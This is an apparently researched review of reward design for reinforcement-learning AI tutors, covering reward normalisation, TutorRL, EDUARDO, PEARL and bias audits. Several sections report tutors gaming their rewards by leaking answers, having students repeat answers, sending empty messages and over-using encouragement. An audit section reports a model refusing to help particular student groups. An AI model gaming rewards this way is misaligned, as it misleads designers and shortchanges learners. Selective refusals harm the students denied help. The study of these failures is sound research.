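Under the simple sum, a short wrong answer gets the same reward as a long correct one. With the gate, the short wrong answer gets no reward, so the long correct one scores higher.

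With the gate, GDPO's accuracy on AIME rose from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the original model's 55.4%, and GRPO's rose from 50.2% to 53.3%. However, long answers also became more common, increasing from 0.2% to 12.3% under GDPO and from 2.1% to 29.2% under GRPO. The weights became more useful, because lowering the weight on length now steadily relaxed the limit. A tutor's designer could similarly reward brevity only when the tutor has not leaked the answer.

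### Two rewards in direct conflict

Suppose a learner is stuck and the tutor produces three replies. A reply receives reward r₁ if it withholds the solution and reward r₂ if it gives the learner enough help to finish. Two of the replies receive only r₁, and the third receives only r₂.

| Reply | r₁ | r₂ | Advantage on r₁ | Advantage on r₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
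| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.58 | −0.58 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −1.15 | 1.15 | 0 |

Liu and colleagues use these rewards as an example of what their method, GDPO, preserves. GRPO gives all three answers an advantage of zero because their totals are equal, whereas GDPO, they write, "would yield non-zero advantages". This is true for each reward separately, but GDPO trains on the sum of the advantages, which is exactly zero for every answer when the weights are equal. Rescaling across the batch leaves the sum at zero, because every prompt's advantages already average zero.

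The two rewards' advantages cancel in a group of any size whenever r₂ equals 1 − r₁, because the rewards then have the same standard deviation and opposite deviations from their means. If the designer halves the weight on r₂, replies 1 and 2 get a positive advantage and reply 3 gets a negative one. The same happens under GRPO with those weights, so in both cases how the conflict is resolved depends on the designer's weights.

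If the rewards are not exact opposites, GDPO can break a tie, though not necessarily for a reason the designer would endorse. Suppose four replies score r₁ = (1, 0, 0, 0) and r₂ = (0, 1, 1, 0). The first three have equal totals, but GDPO gives the first an advantage of 0.63 and the next two 0.37 each. It favors the first because success on r₁ is rarer in this group, even though a school might think r₂ matters more.

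Separate normalisation therefore still adds scores, and it cannot determine which of two conflicting objectives should take priority. *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies* (2026) similarly criticises GDPO as a form of implicit reward weighting. *GD²PO* (2026) responds to the cancellation by discarding answers whose advantages conflict severely and giving less influence to prompts with many such answers. This can keep conflicting signals out of the update, but a strict filter would discard all three replies to the stuck learner, so the tutor would learn nothing from them.

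### The hidden weight in the spread

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes how much each reward counts. Olaleye, Moribo and colleagues (2026), in *Whitened Advantage Summation Policy Optimization*, show that GDPO in effect gives reward k a weight of

wₖ / σₖ(x)

on prompt x, where σₖ(x) is that reward's standard deviation in the rollout group. The less a reward varies on a prompt, the more each point of it counts there, unless it does not vary at all.

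Suppose a judge scores two replies 0.90 and 0.30 for guidance, and 0.70 and 0.72 for clarity. The totals are 1.60 and 1.02, so GRPO favours the first reply. GDPO gives the first reply +0.71 for guidance and −0.71 for clarity, which add up to zero. A difference of 0.02, which could easily be noise in the judge's scores, cancels a difference of 0.60.

Olaleye and colleagues note that this matters less for yes-or-no rewards. With four answers, the standard deviation is either 0.50 or 0.58, unless all four get the same reward, but the range widens in larger groups. With 16 answers, as in the mathematics experiments, it is 0.25 if one answer succeeds and 0.52 if eight do, so a success counts about twice as much when only one answer succeeds.

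GRPO has a related problem even with a single reward. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) points out that dividing by the standard deviation reweights whole prompts, so the expected update generally differs from the one that would maximise the original average. For a tutor, this division can undo an attempt to make training fairer. If a school wants group B's learners to count four times as much and multiplies all the rewards in their dialogues by four, the deviations from the mean and the standard deviation both become four times as large, so the advantages stay the same. The school would instead have to multiply the advantages after the division, leave the division out, or train on more of group B's dialogues.

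If every answer earns the same main reward, all the variation comes from the bonus, and normalisation enlarges even a small bonus to full size. In *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026), agents earned extra reward for predicting what they would observe next. Changing that reward's coefficient over a tenfold range hardly changed the size of the normalised signal, and training collapsed in every case.

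Correlated rewards add another hidden weight. Suppose accuracy has a weight of 1, format has a weight of 0.3, and their advantages have a correlation of 0.9. The covariance of the summed advantage with accuracy is 1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 1.27, and with format it is 0.3 + 1 × 0.9 = 1.20. Format is almost as closely tied to the update as accuracy, despite its small weight. Olaleye and colleagues acknowledge that this is a distortion only under some interpretations of the weights.

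Their remedy removes the correlation between rewards before adding the advantages, but it can turn a reward into a penalty. With weights a > b > 0, this happens to the reward with the smaller weight when the correlation exceeds 2ab/(a² + b²), which is 0.55 for weights of 1 and 0.3. In a mathematics experiment with two nearly identical rewards, the average format reward fell from 0.67 to 0.13 during training. In tool use with three or four rewards, training reward was almost 4% higher than with GDPO, but accuracy on new problems was slightly lower.

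### Later tests of GDPO

Other researchers have had mixed results with GDPO. Chen, van Krieken and colleagues (2026), in *Question-Specific Knowledge Graphs for Efficient Visual Reasoning*, found that it improved accuracy by an average of 2% over GRPO. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training runs, records four attempts at normalising each reward separately, none of which beat a baseline with a single gated reward. One run crashed or became unstable and another ran out of memory, so this was not a clean test. *What Broke & Why* attributes the results to normalising every reward, which diluted the signal for correctness, and recommends giving secondary rewards only when the answer is correct.

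Developers can also combine the two approaches. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) normalises three rewards separately, then adds prompt-dependent gates and a veto against answers that exploit the reward.

### PEARL

*PEARL* (Chang, Zhang et al., 2026) applied separate normalisation to a mathematics tutor. The tutor talks to a simulated student whose knowledge and habits the researchers can set. A reward model then scores the whole dialogue on eight criteria, including accuracy, answer leakage, guidance, adaptation to the student and emotional support. An incomplete dialogue gets zero on all eight.

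Before normalising, the training program rounds each dimension's score to 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, which reduces the problem with tiny differences. Clarity scores of 0.70 and 0.72 both become 0.7, so the difference between them no longer affects the advantages. But scores of 0.79 and 0.81 become 0.7 and 0.9, so rounding can also enlarge a small difference. The program then calculates an advantage for each dimension and takes a weighted average of the eight. The weights are equal by default, but the designer can make them depend on the simulated student's state.

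Chang and colleagues added these steps one at a time. In the table, higher scores are better, and the last column gives the average number of rounds per dialogue.

| Training | Average score | Leakage control | Guidance | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning on whole dialogues | 88.6 | 74.1 | 91.2 | 16.7 |
| With separate normalisation | 91.0 | 84.7 | 92.8 | 16.4 |
| With rounding as well | 92.1 | 84.7 | 93.3 | 15.0 |
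| With a penalty for long dialogues as well | 92.9 | 89.3 | 88.6 | 6.9 |

Separate normalisation mainly improved leakage control, while accuracy fell slightly, from 87.3 to 86.6. These scores come from PEARL's own reward model, so some of the improvement may reflect a better fit to that model. Other evidence supports the complete system but does not isolate the effect of separate normalisation. A different AI judge scored the trained tutor 84.2 and the original model 69.1. Experienced teachers preferred the trained tutor's dialogues about two thirds of the time, but they preferred GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash to PEARL.

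Normalisation can undo the intended priority of quality over length. On each dimension, the penalty for long dialogues is too small to push a dialogue below one with a lower rounded score, so length should only break ties. But suppose two dialogues have the same rounded scores on seven dimensions, and the longer one is a level better on guidance. On each of the seven tied dimensions, length is the only difference, and normalisation turns it into an advantage of 0.71 for the shorter dialogue. The longer one gets the same advantage only on guidance. The shorter dialogue therefore has an average advantage of (7 × 0.71 − 0.71)/8, or about 0.53, and training favours it despite its worse guidance. This effect is weaker in larger and more varied groups, but it may help explain why guidance fell from 93.3 to 88.6 when the researchers added the penalty.

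### EduAlign

Song, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *EduAlign*, trained educational assistants for helpfulness, personalisation and creativity, each scored from 0 to 5. Their algorithm gives more weight to objectives that are further from full marks. For each objective, it calculates an answer's credit as

c = (1 − μ₋ᵢ/5)² − (1 − μ/5)²,

where μ is the rollout group's average score and μ₋ᵢ is the average without answer i. The credit is positive if removing the answer would leave the group further from full marks. When training of the smaller model began, creativity averaged about 2.75 and helpfulness about 4.06. An extra point of creativity therefore earned roughly 2.4 times as much credit as an extra point of helpfulness.

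The algorithm averages the credits over the three objectives and reduces the average by up to half if some credits are positive and others negative. It then normalises the results within the group.

This method does not cancel the conflict over the stuck learner. With full marks set to 1 instead of 5, reply 3 gets an advantage of 1.41 and the other two get −0.71 each. The algorithm favours the reply that helps the learner finish because only one of the three did so, while two withheld the solution. The final normalisation removes the reduction for conflicting credits here. A school that cared more about withholding solutions would want the opposite result.

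Song and colleagues compared their method with GRPO and GDPO on 200 questions collected in interviews with school pupils. Five researchers and doctoral students in educational AI rated the answers without knowing which model had written them.

| Model size | GRPO | GDPO | EduAlign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | 4.31 | 4.25 | 4.40 |
| 32B | 4.44 | 4.42 | 4.56 |

GDPO scored slightly below GRPO at both sizes, so normalising each reward separately did not help in this test. The three rewards already shared a scale, which may have left less to correct.

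In the ablations, removing the extra weight for weaker objectives lowered the 7B model's average from 8.85 to 8.64 on one educational benchmark and from 3.90 to 3.73 on another. Removing the reduction for conflicts lowered the averages to 8.79 and 3.69, but slightly raised personalisation on the second benchmark. The differences are small and the paper reports no repeated runs. Neither EduAlign nor PEARL measured what real students learned, or whether some groups of learners got worse teaching than others.

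### Updates that help every objective

Some methods check for conflict by calculating a separate gradient for each objective. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the model's parameters that would improve that objective fastest. If two gradients point in partly opposite directions, updating the model with their sum can improve one objective at the expense of the other.

In a model with only two parameters, the gradients might be (4, 0) for objective 1 and (−1, 1) for objective 2. Their sum is (3, 1). Multiplying the matching entries of a small update and an objective's gradient, then adding the results, estimates the update's effect on that objective. Using the sum as the update gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 0 = 12 for objective 1 and 3 × (−1) + 1 × 1 = −2 for objective 2, so it would make objective 2 worse.

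A standard remedy is to find the shortest vector among all weighted averages of the gradients. Here the weights are about 0.23 and 0.77, and the vector is (0.15, 0.77), which improves each objective by about 0.62. If the shortest vector is zero, no small change can improve every objective at once, and training stops at a policy called Pareto stationary.

This calculation takes a lot of compute for a language model with billions of parameters. Pareto Multi-Objective Alignment (PAMA), which Qiang He and Setareh Maghsudi proposed in 2025, replaces it with a simpler problem that has a direct solution. They prove that training converges to a Pareto stationary policy.

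That guarantee does not help when two rewards conflict directly. If one reward always equals 1 minus the other, as with the stuck learner, their gradients are exact opposites. Every policy is then Pareto stationary, including the tutor's policy before training.

When several outcomes are possible, the units chosen for the scores can influence which one training reaches. If the designer in the two-parameter example multiplied objective 2's scores by ten, that objective's gradient would become (−10, 10) and the shortest vector would be about (1.35, 1.89). Measured in the original units, this update would improve objective 1 ten times as much as objective 2, whereas the earlier update improved both equally.

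*Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives* (2026) presents a method that makes the trade-off explicit and, like direct preference optimisation, learns directly from preference pairs. The method takes a weighted sum of the objectives' gradients, then adjusts the update to limit harm to any one objective. The paper proves that the method converges to points where no small change improves every objective, while taking account of the designer's weights. A school that used it would still have to choose those weights.

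## What happened when tutors were trained on combined rewards

Several research groups have trained tutors on combined rewards and then examined how the tutors taught. Some rewards included an objective, but another score outweighed it. Others left an objective out, so no choice of weights could have protected it.

### TutorRL's penalty for giving away answers

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained TutorRL, a mathematics tutor, in conversations with a simulated student. The tutor started as the language model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the student was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which did not change during training. The researchers used 10,000 problems for training and another 500 for testing, and the student could solve about 25% of them alone. For each training problem, the tutor and student held eight separate conversations of up to 16 turns.

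After each conversation, the student tried the same problem eight times with the whole conversation still in view. Another model judged the tutor, checking twice whether it had given too much away and twice whether its style was suitable. A conversation passed only if all four verdicts were favourable. The main reward was

R = s + λ(a − 1),

where s is the share of the student's attempts that were correct, and a is 1 if the conversation passed and 0 if it failed. If the student got six of the eight attempts right, a passing conversation earned 0.75 and a failing one earned 0.75 − λ.

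The easiest way for a tutor to raise the solve rate, s, is to state the answer, because the student can read it during the test. With λ = 0.5, stating the answer still increases the total reward if it raises s by more than 50 percentage points. With λ above 1, a failing conversation can never receive a higher reward than a passing one, because s can't exceed 1.

The next table shows how many percentage points the student's solve rate rose after a conversation and how often the tutor leaked the answer. A judge from a different model family measured leakage in these tests.

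| Training | Rise in solve rate | Answer leakage |
|---|---|---|
| None | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Fixed reward of −1 for failing | 12.6 | 5.3% |

Without a penalty, training tripled both the benefit to the student and the leakage. A penalty of 0.5 removed most of the leakage, cutting it by 64 points, while reducing the rise in the solve rate by only 5 points. Raising the penalty from 0.5 to 1.5 cut leakage by another 20 points but lowered the solve rate by 10 points.

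A version of TutorRL kept most of its ability to solve competition mathematics problems, even though the reward did not directly measure it. The model scored 73.6% on a set of these problems, compared with 75.4% before training. A model trained to imitate conversations that the judges had accepted scored 66.0%.

### Higher penalties did not always reduce leakage

Raising λ from 0.75 to 1 increased leakage from 10.6% to 18.4% and slightly lowered the solve rate, so the tutor trained with λ = 1 is not Pareto optimal. The tutor trained with λ = 1.25 also did better than it on both measures.

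If training always found the best tutor for its reward, a higher penalty could never lead to more failing conversations. Suppose the best tutor under penalty λ₁ has an average solve rate of s₁ and a failure rate of p₁, and the best tutor under a higher penalty λ₂ has s₂ and p₂. Each does at least as well as the other under its own penalty, so

s₁ − λ₁p₁ ≥ s₂ − λ₁p₂ and s₂ − λ₂p₂ ≥ s₁ − λ₂p₁.

Adding the two inequalities gives (λ₂ − λ₁)(p₁ − p₂) ≥ 0, so p₂ can't be larger than p₁.

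Part of the discrepancy may come from measurement, because the penalty also covered poor style and a different model judged the training conversations. But training probably also failed to maximize the reward. If leakage stands in for failure, the tutor trained with λ = 1 scores 24.7 − 18.4 = 6.3 under that penalty, while the tutors trained with 0.75, 1.25 and 1.5 would score 14.7, 14.0 and 15.8. The rise in leakage is too large to be explained by chance variation in the 500 test conversations, but chance variation in training could explain it, because the paper reports only one result for each penalty. A designer therefore can't assume that a small increase in the penalty will make the tutor slightly more careful.

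Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues also tried a gate, which gave every failing conversation a reward of −1 however well the student did afterwards. The tutor trained with it leaked about as rarely as the one trained with λ = 1.5, but raised the solve rate by 8.6 points less. One possible reason is that when all eight conversations about a problem fail, the gate gives them the same reward, while the ordinary formula still ranks them by solve rate. When the tutor could write hidden notes before each reply, the gated version raised the solve rate by 20.5 points with 6.9% leakage. With λ = 1.5, hidden notes reduced the rise from 21.2 to 17.0 points, so it is unclear from this experiment which rule is better.

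A tutor can satisfy judges of teaching style without helping the student much. A tutor trained without the solve rate in its reward leaked answers in only 3.4% of conversations, but it raised the solve rate by 7.6 points, less than the untrained model did.

The judges could also miss bad teaching. In the paper's example of good guidance, someone enters 81 on a calculator and gets 9 by pressing the square-root key instead of the squaring key. The correct answer is 6,561. The tutor, trained with λ = 0.75, wrongly tells the student that the answer would have been 81, then says it isn't giving the answer away. The judges' instructions covered leakage and style but not mathematical accuracy, so only the student's later attempts could lower the reward for such an error.

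### EDUARDO's test on a new problem

Macina, Kapur and Sachan (2026), in *The Assistance Dilemma*, changed what the reward measures. Their training method, EDUARDO, tests the simulated student on a new problem with the same structure as the one in the conversation. After discussing the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, for example, the student has to find the sum for 34,034. During the test, the student can see only its own messages from the conversation, so it can't look up the tutor's explanation.

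The student, again Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, tries the new problem 16 times without any tutoring and 16 times after the conversation. If the share of correct attempts rises from b to c, the learning gain is

(c − b) / (1 − b),

which is the fraction of the possible improvement that the student achieved. A rise from 4 correct attempts to 10 gives a gain of 0.375/0.75 = 0.5. If the share falls, the gain is simply c − b. The reward also discounts positive gains when the tutor's messages or hidden reasoning are too long.

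The gain counts only if everything the tutor says is correct and the tutor does not hand over the solution. A language model votes three times on each condition, and a conversation that fails either one gets a reward of −0.2. A conversation that meets both conditions but lowers the student's share of correct attempts by 30 percentage points gets −0.3, which is less than the reward for failing a condition.

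To find out what each part contributed, the researchers trained a 4-billion-parameter tutor with the full method and then with one part removed at a time. The win rate in the table is how often MathTutorBench's reward model scored the tutor's reply higher than a human teacher's.

| Training | Learning gain | Answer leakage | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| No gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
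| Tutor's words visible in the test | 0.24 | 13% | 65% |
| Test on the same problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |

Removing the gates roughly doubled leakage but hardly changed the learning gain. The leakage figure for visible words is unreliable, because 27% of that tutor's turns reached the student empty, and an empty message can't reveal anything. The 95% interval for leakage was 27% to 35% with the full method and 57% to 65% without gates. These intervals account for chance variation in the test problems but not for differences between training runs, because Macina and colleagues trained each version only once. They also used only one model size.

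The version that tested students on the same problem kept both gates, but leakage was still 47%. Giving away a solution is more useful when the student will face the same problem again, so another part of the reward encouraged leakage. This suggests that gates work better when no other part of the reward favours what they are meant to prevent.

### Equal rewards for different teaching

Hiding the tutor's words did not stop it from giving away answers, because a student can repeat the solution in its own messages, which stay visible. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state an answer and ask the student to repeat it. Some tutors also sent messages with no content and were rewarded for progress the student made alone. The correctness gate now also rejects both behaviors.

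Suppose the student solves 25% of its attempts at the new problem without help, and 44% after a conversation that uses either telling or guiding. Both conversations then have a gain of about 0.25. Without gates, they get equal rewards and therefore equal advantages, so training doesn't favor either one. With gates, guiding still earns 0.25 but telling earns −0.2.

The simulated student made this problem worse because its gains varied little between tutors. Most competent tutors produced gains between 0.19 and 0.29, and even two that leaked answers in 83% and 93% of conversations produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts, so Macina and colleagues judge tutors mainly by other tests.

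The gates did not remove leakage either. After training, the tutors with 4, 9 and 14 billion parameters leaked in 25% to 32% of conversations. The largest, with 27 billion, leaked in 9%, the same as before training. Leakage fell most clearly in the 14-billion-parameter model, which had leaked in 98% of conversations before training.

### Teaching moves that the reward did not measure

Macina and colleagues also counted how often the largest tutor used different teaching moves before and after training. They ran it on 100 of the tutoring moments collected by Zhang and colleagues, and an AI judge sorted its actions into 13 kinds of move defined by Zhang's team.

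| Move | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Guiding questions | 23.2% | 41.4% |
| Asking the student to explain or justify | 9.0% | 21.8% |
| Explaining or solving together | 18.5% | 3.9% |
| Supplying answers or steps | 15.5% | 2.2% |
| Praise and check-ins | 1.7% | 2.0% |

The gate against handing over solutions accounts for much of the drop in explaining and giving answers. No part of the reward was specifically for asking students to justify their work, but doing so makes them write down reasoning that they can use in the test. The instructions during training may also have contributed, since they included the claim that students remember best what they put into their own words.

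During training, the tutors stopped setting independent work, the category Zhang and colleagues use when a tutor steps back and lets the student attempt the work alone. Human tutors withdraw help gradually so that learners can eventually manage without it, but the benefit appears over several problems. Each EDUARDO conversation covers only one problem, and a turn spent stepping back replaces one that could raise the student's score on the coming test. Training therefore removed a move that matters for pedagogical utility, even though the reward depends on a test the student takes without the tutor.

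Praise and check-ins were rare before training and remained rare. They did not affect the simulated student's score, because the student was a language model, which does not become discouraged after repeated mistakes. A real pupil might give up without encouragement. Behavior that serves an objective left out of the reward can therefore stay at its earlier level or disappear, depending on whether it competes with behavior that earns reward.

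EDUARDO's reward contained no score for independence or encouragement, so adding scores together did not cause either loss, and changing the existing weights could not have reversed them. The designer could reward independence by testing the student after a session of several problems in which the tutor gradually helps less, and could score encouragement directly, as Chang and colleagues did with emotional support in PEARL. TutorRL's leakage with λ = 0.5 differs because the reward did penalise leakage, but a larger gain in the solve rate could outweigh the penalty, so a different weight could help.

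### Rewards over two time spans

*Beyond Pedagogical Principles* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) rewarded a tutor for both the quality of each reply and its effect on the rest of the conversation. At each turn, the tutor proposed two replies. GPT-4o scored each for clarity, brevity and guidance that did not reveal the solution. A program then simulated two continuations of the conversation for each reply, stopping when the student solved the problem or after ten turns. Replies that led to shorter conversations got a higher score.

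The researchers compared a weighted sum of these scores with strict dominance, which selects a reply only if it beats the average of the proposed replies on both scores. With two replies, one has to beat the other on both, so the method discards every pair in which the scores conflict. The weighted sum produced 7,106 training pairs, and strict dominance produced 3,778.

In the training pairs chosen by the weighted sum, preferred replies averaged 60.8 for teaching quality and rejected replies 58.2, a difference of only 2.6 points. Under strict dominance, the averages were 71.1 and 46.2. The difference in conversation length was about four turns under either rule. The tutor therefore learned mostly to finish sooner from the weighted-sum pairs, even though GPT-4o had scored every reply for teaching quality.

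The next table shows the results for tutors based on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Success is the share of conversations in which the simulated student solved the problem.

| Tutor | Teaching quality | Success | Average turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tutoring instructions | 52.7 | 75% | 3.5 |
| Instructions to ask guiding questions | 68.1 | 38% | 7.7 |
| Imitation of tutoring dialogues | 66.2 | 45% | 7.5 |
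| Weighted sum | 69.9 | 63% | 6.6 |
| Strict dominance | 72.7 | 60% | 7.1 |

Both rules improved on imitation in quality and success, so these two objectives did not conflict over the whole range. Strict dominance gave better teaching, while the weighted sum gave slightly more success, possibly because it had more data. When Shi and colleagues used only half of the weighted sum's pairs, its success rate was 58%.

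Raising the weight on the length of the conversation from 0 to 25 also produced a large improvement in success with little loss of teaching quality. Success rose from 40% to 65%, while quality fell from 70.7 but stayed above 68.

Rewarding short conversations raised the success rate more than rewarding success itself, which raised it only to 54%. One likely reason is that with two simulated continuations, a reply's success rate can only be 0, 50% or 100%, so many replies tie, while the number of turns distinguishes more of them. But speed is a risky substitute for learning, since the tutor without instructions was the fastest and had the highest success rate largely because it gave answers away. Only the score for teaching quality discouraged this.

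The student also does not take a test alone after the conversation, so a reply that made the conversation longer but helped the student with the next problem would get no credit for that help.

### Encouragement that crowded out learning

Encouragement was too rare in EDUARDO, but a reward can also make it too common. In *Pedagogical Safety in Educational Reinforcement Learning*, Olukola and Rahimi (2026) simulated a tutor that chose among eight actions, such as giving a hint or setting an exercise, instead of writing text. It taught 27 Python programming concepts to three types of simulated learner. They assumed that encouragement raised engagement more than any other action but taught nothing. They acknowledge that this is a worst case, since encouragement may keep real learners going.

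The study tested four tutor designs, each in 30 sessions of 150 actions. The combined reward weighted engagement at 0.3, learning at 0.5 and the suitability of the action at 0.2. The fourth design kept this reward but added two limits. The tutor could teach a concept only after the learner knew its prerequisites, and the tutor's last ten actions had to demand enough mental effort on average.

| Design | Share of encouragement | Severity index |
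|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 25.8% | 0.645 |
| Learning only | 1.9% | 0.105 |
| Combined reward | 32.6% | 0.317 |
| Combined reward with limits | 12.2% | 0.102 |

The combined reward led to more encouragement than rewarding engagement alone, even though learning had the largest weight. The units of the scores help explain this. The program multiplied changes in engagement by 3 and changes in learning by 100, and weighted them 0.3 and 0.5. Encouragement could raise engagement by 0.8, which added 0.3 × 3 × 0.8 = 0.72 to the reward. A typical step in learning was about 0.01, which added 0.5 × 100 × 0.01 = 0.5. Teaching actions could also raise engagement, so this comparison is incomplete, but the weights alone were clearly a misleading guide to the rewards the tutor would receive.

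Unlike encouragement in EDUARDO, learning here was measured by the reward but outweighed by another score. On these rough figures, learning would need at least 2.4 times the weight of engagement for a typical learning step to match one act of encouragement. Olukola and Rahimi conclude that reward design alone may be insufficient, but they tested only one set of weights. Rewarding only learning, with no limits imposed, almost eliminated the excess encouragement.

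The severity index is meant to detect reward hacking, in which a system earns a high reward through behavior its designer did not want. It multiplies a tutor's total reward, as a share of the highest total in the experiment, by a measure of how often the tutor broke three rules, which require steady progress, enough mental effort and a balance between engagement and learning. The tutor trained on the combined reward scores 0.524 × 0.606 = 0.317. Part of the fall from 0.317 to 0.102 follows from the design, because one of the limits enforces the effort rule that the index also counts.

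That limit still changed how the tutor behaved. When the researchers removed it and kept only the limit on prerequisites, some sessions became repetitive. In one, the tutor gave the same kind of simple explanation in 137 of its 150 actions. Learners gained more on average with the limits than with the combined reward alone, but the differences were not statistically significant.

### Simulated students and AI judges

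A leakage rate depends heavily on who judges it and how. Macina and colleagues also ran TutorRL in their own test, where it leaked in 83% of conversations, although most of the versions that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues trained with a penalty had leaked in less than 20%. The untrained model also leaked far more in the new test (93%) than in the original (29%), so much of the difference probably comes from the tests. Under EDUARDO's strict rules, a tutor leaks if it names the key method before the student has tried anything, or if it asks a question that gives away the main step, such as what the student gets after factoring out x. The judge and the tutor's instructions also differed. These results show that a tutor can leak rarely under one definition and often under another, so the 83% is not evidence that TutorRL's training failed.

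The measures of teaching quality have similar limits. After training, EDUARDO's largest tutor beat human teachers in 89% of comparisons on one set of dialogues, up from 82%, but its win rate on another set fell from 84% to 82%. These figures come from MathTutorBench's reward model, which favors guiding questions, and this may explain some of the trained tutor's success.

The counts of teaching moves also rely on an AI judge. Zhang and colleagues tested how well such judges recognise moments when experienced teachers think a tutor made the work more demanding. Two Gemini models each found only 43% of these moments. Macina and colleagues used a different Gemini model and classified individual moves, so the 43% figure does not apply directly. Still, the tutor may have set some independent work even though their judge counted none.

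Another risk of training with a simulated student is that the tutor may learn what works on that student but not on people. *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues* (2026) notes that hardly any research thoroughly tests how closely simulated students resemble real ones. Many studies instead ask a language model whether the simulated student's replies fit the personality in its instructions. A simulated student can pass that test and still respond to a hint as no child would.

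Adak and colleagues note that simulation can make a tutor look better than it is, because the simulated student may only pretend to be confused, may already know the answer, or may learn unrealistically fast. TutorRL and EDUARDO reduce the first risk by using a weak model that makes real mistakes instead of telling a strong one to act confused. But a language model may not make the same mistakes as a child, and both projects trained against only one model. Shi and colleagues also tested their tutors with a second simulated student, based on Llama instead of Qwen. The tutor trained on the weighted sum succeeded in 63% of conversations, compared with 49% for the tutor trained by imitation, so its advantage did not depend entirely on the student it had trained with.

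Records of real learners could make simulations more realistic. *StudentSim* (2026) trained a simulated chess student on such records and used it to train a tutor. The tutor saw a wrong move that a real student had made and offered guidance, and the simulated student then chose a new move. The reward depended on how much higher a chess program rated the new move than the original one. This produced a better tutor than using GPT-5.4 to play the student. The paper presents the experiment as a proof of concept, and the reward measured only improvement on the same problem immediately after advice.

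Training with real students is also possible, at least for simpler decisions. Adak and colleagues describe a five-month high school trial by Chung and colleagues, in which reinforcement learning chose the difficulty of practice problems and a language model acted as the tutor. These students did better on an unaided final exam than those who received the problems in a fixed order. The trial shows that reinforcement learning can improve what students later do alone, but it was used to order the problems, not to train the tutor's replies.

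### What the experiments measured about equity

None of these rewards included equity. TutorRL and EDUARDO each used one simulated student, so there were no learner groups to compare. Shi and colleagues trained their simulated student to imitate a range of abilities but reported only overall averages. The chess experiment used a student that represented the whole population so that the tutor would not adapt to one person's habits. Such a student could hide a group that responds differently to advice, just as pooled ratings can hide a minority's preferences.

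Olukola and Rahimi came closest to measuring equity because they reported learning separately for each type of learner. The table shows the average gain in knowledge across all 27 concepts, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Design | Struggling | Average | Advanced | Gap between advanced and struggling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Engagement only | 0.011 | 0.013 | 0.013 | 0.002 |
| Learning only | 0.014 | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.007 |
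| Combined reward | 0.010 | 0.012 | 0.016 | 0.006 |
| Combined reward with limits | 0.013 | 0.017 | 0.022 | 0.009 |

Rewarding engagement alone gave the smallest gap between groups because advanced learners gained little, as in levelling down. Adding limits to the combined reward raised every group's average gain but widened the gap. If the school cared most about the lowest group gain, it would choose the reward for learning alone, though that gain was only 0.001 higher than under the combined reward with limits.

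These gaps are weak evidence about real learners, because the simulation assumed that advanced learners gain 1.5 times as much as struggling ones from the same teaching. When the reward was for learning alone, the gains had exactly that ratio. The comparison between designs is more informative, but a fairer tutor would have to overcome a difference that the researchers built into the simulation.

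EDUARDO's formula for learning gains could also affect equity if a developer used it with real pupils. It divides a pupil's improvement by the most they could have improved. A rise from 70% to 80% gives a gain of 0.33, while a rise from 10% to 20% gives 0.11, so the same ten points would count three times as much for the pupil who was already ahead.

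## Checking whether learners are treated unequally

None of these rewards measured equity, so a designer has to check separately whether the trained tutor treats learners unequally. An audit compares the explanations the tutor gives to learners who differ only in background, while a trial with real learners compares how much each group learns. Both are necessary because identical explanations can help one group much more than another.

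### How an audit works

Suppose a pupil adds 1/2 and 1/3 and gets 2/5. An auditor gives the tutor this answer and a record of the pupil's earlier work, and asks for a reply. The auditor then repeats the request, changing only a phrase about the pupil's background, such as "from a low-income family". Since the answer and the record stay the same, a consistent difference between the replies must come from the phrase.

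A tutor's replies also vary by chance, so the auditor needs many questions and several replies to each version of a question. One version should mention no background, so that when two groups get different explanations, the auditor can see which group's explanations changed. The auditor should also test combinations of traits, since a tutor may treat two groups well but treat people who belong to both badly.

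An evaluation should report results for each group alongside the average. If a tutor simplifies physics for immigrant pupils but makes mathematics harder for them, the two differences can cancel out in an overall score.

### Two audits of explanations

*LLMs are Biased Teachers* (Weissburg, Anand and colleagues, 2024) tested nine models with 27 labels, including "low-income", "physically disabled" and "female". In one task, the model chose the most suitable of several ready-made explanations. In the other, it wrote its own, and the researchers estimated the school grade needed to read it by averaging the results of three readability formulas.

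To compare categories such as income and religion, they turned each label's average level F into a standard score:

z = (F − category mean) / (category standard deviation).

Mean Absolute Bias is the average of the absolute values of these scores, and Maximum Difference Bias is the highest score minus the lowest. Mean Absolute Bias was highest for income, and Maximum Difference Bias was highest for income and disability. Both were lowest for sex and race.

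As written, the formula removes the size of the gap between labels because it divides by the standard deviation, as group-relative training does. If a category has two labels with average grade levels of 10.0 and 10.1, their scores are −1 and +1, the same as for levels of 8 and 13. An audit should therefore also report the gap in grade levels.

The direction of the differences depended on the task. When GPT-4o chose news articles, it picked easier ones for female students than for male students, and harder ones for physically disabled students than for able-bodied ones. When it wrote explanations, both patterns reversed. Llama 3.1 405B refused to choose an explanation in more than 90% of cases for Black and Native American students, but in fewer than 20% for any other label. Weissburg and colleagues left these refusals out of the scores. An audit of a working tutor should count them, because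 a student who gets no explanation is worse off than one who gets a simple one.

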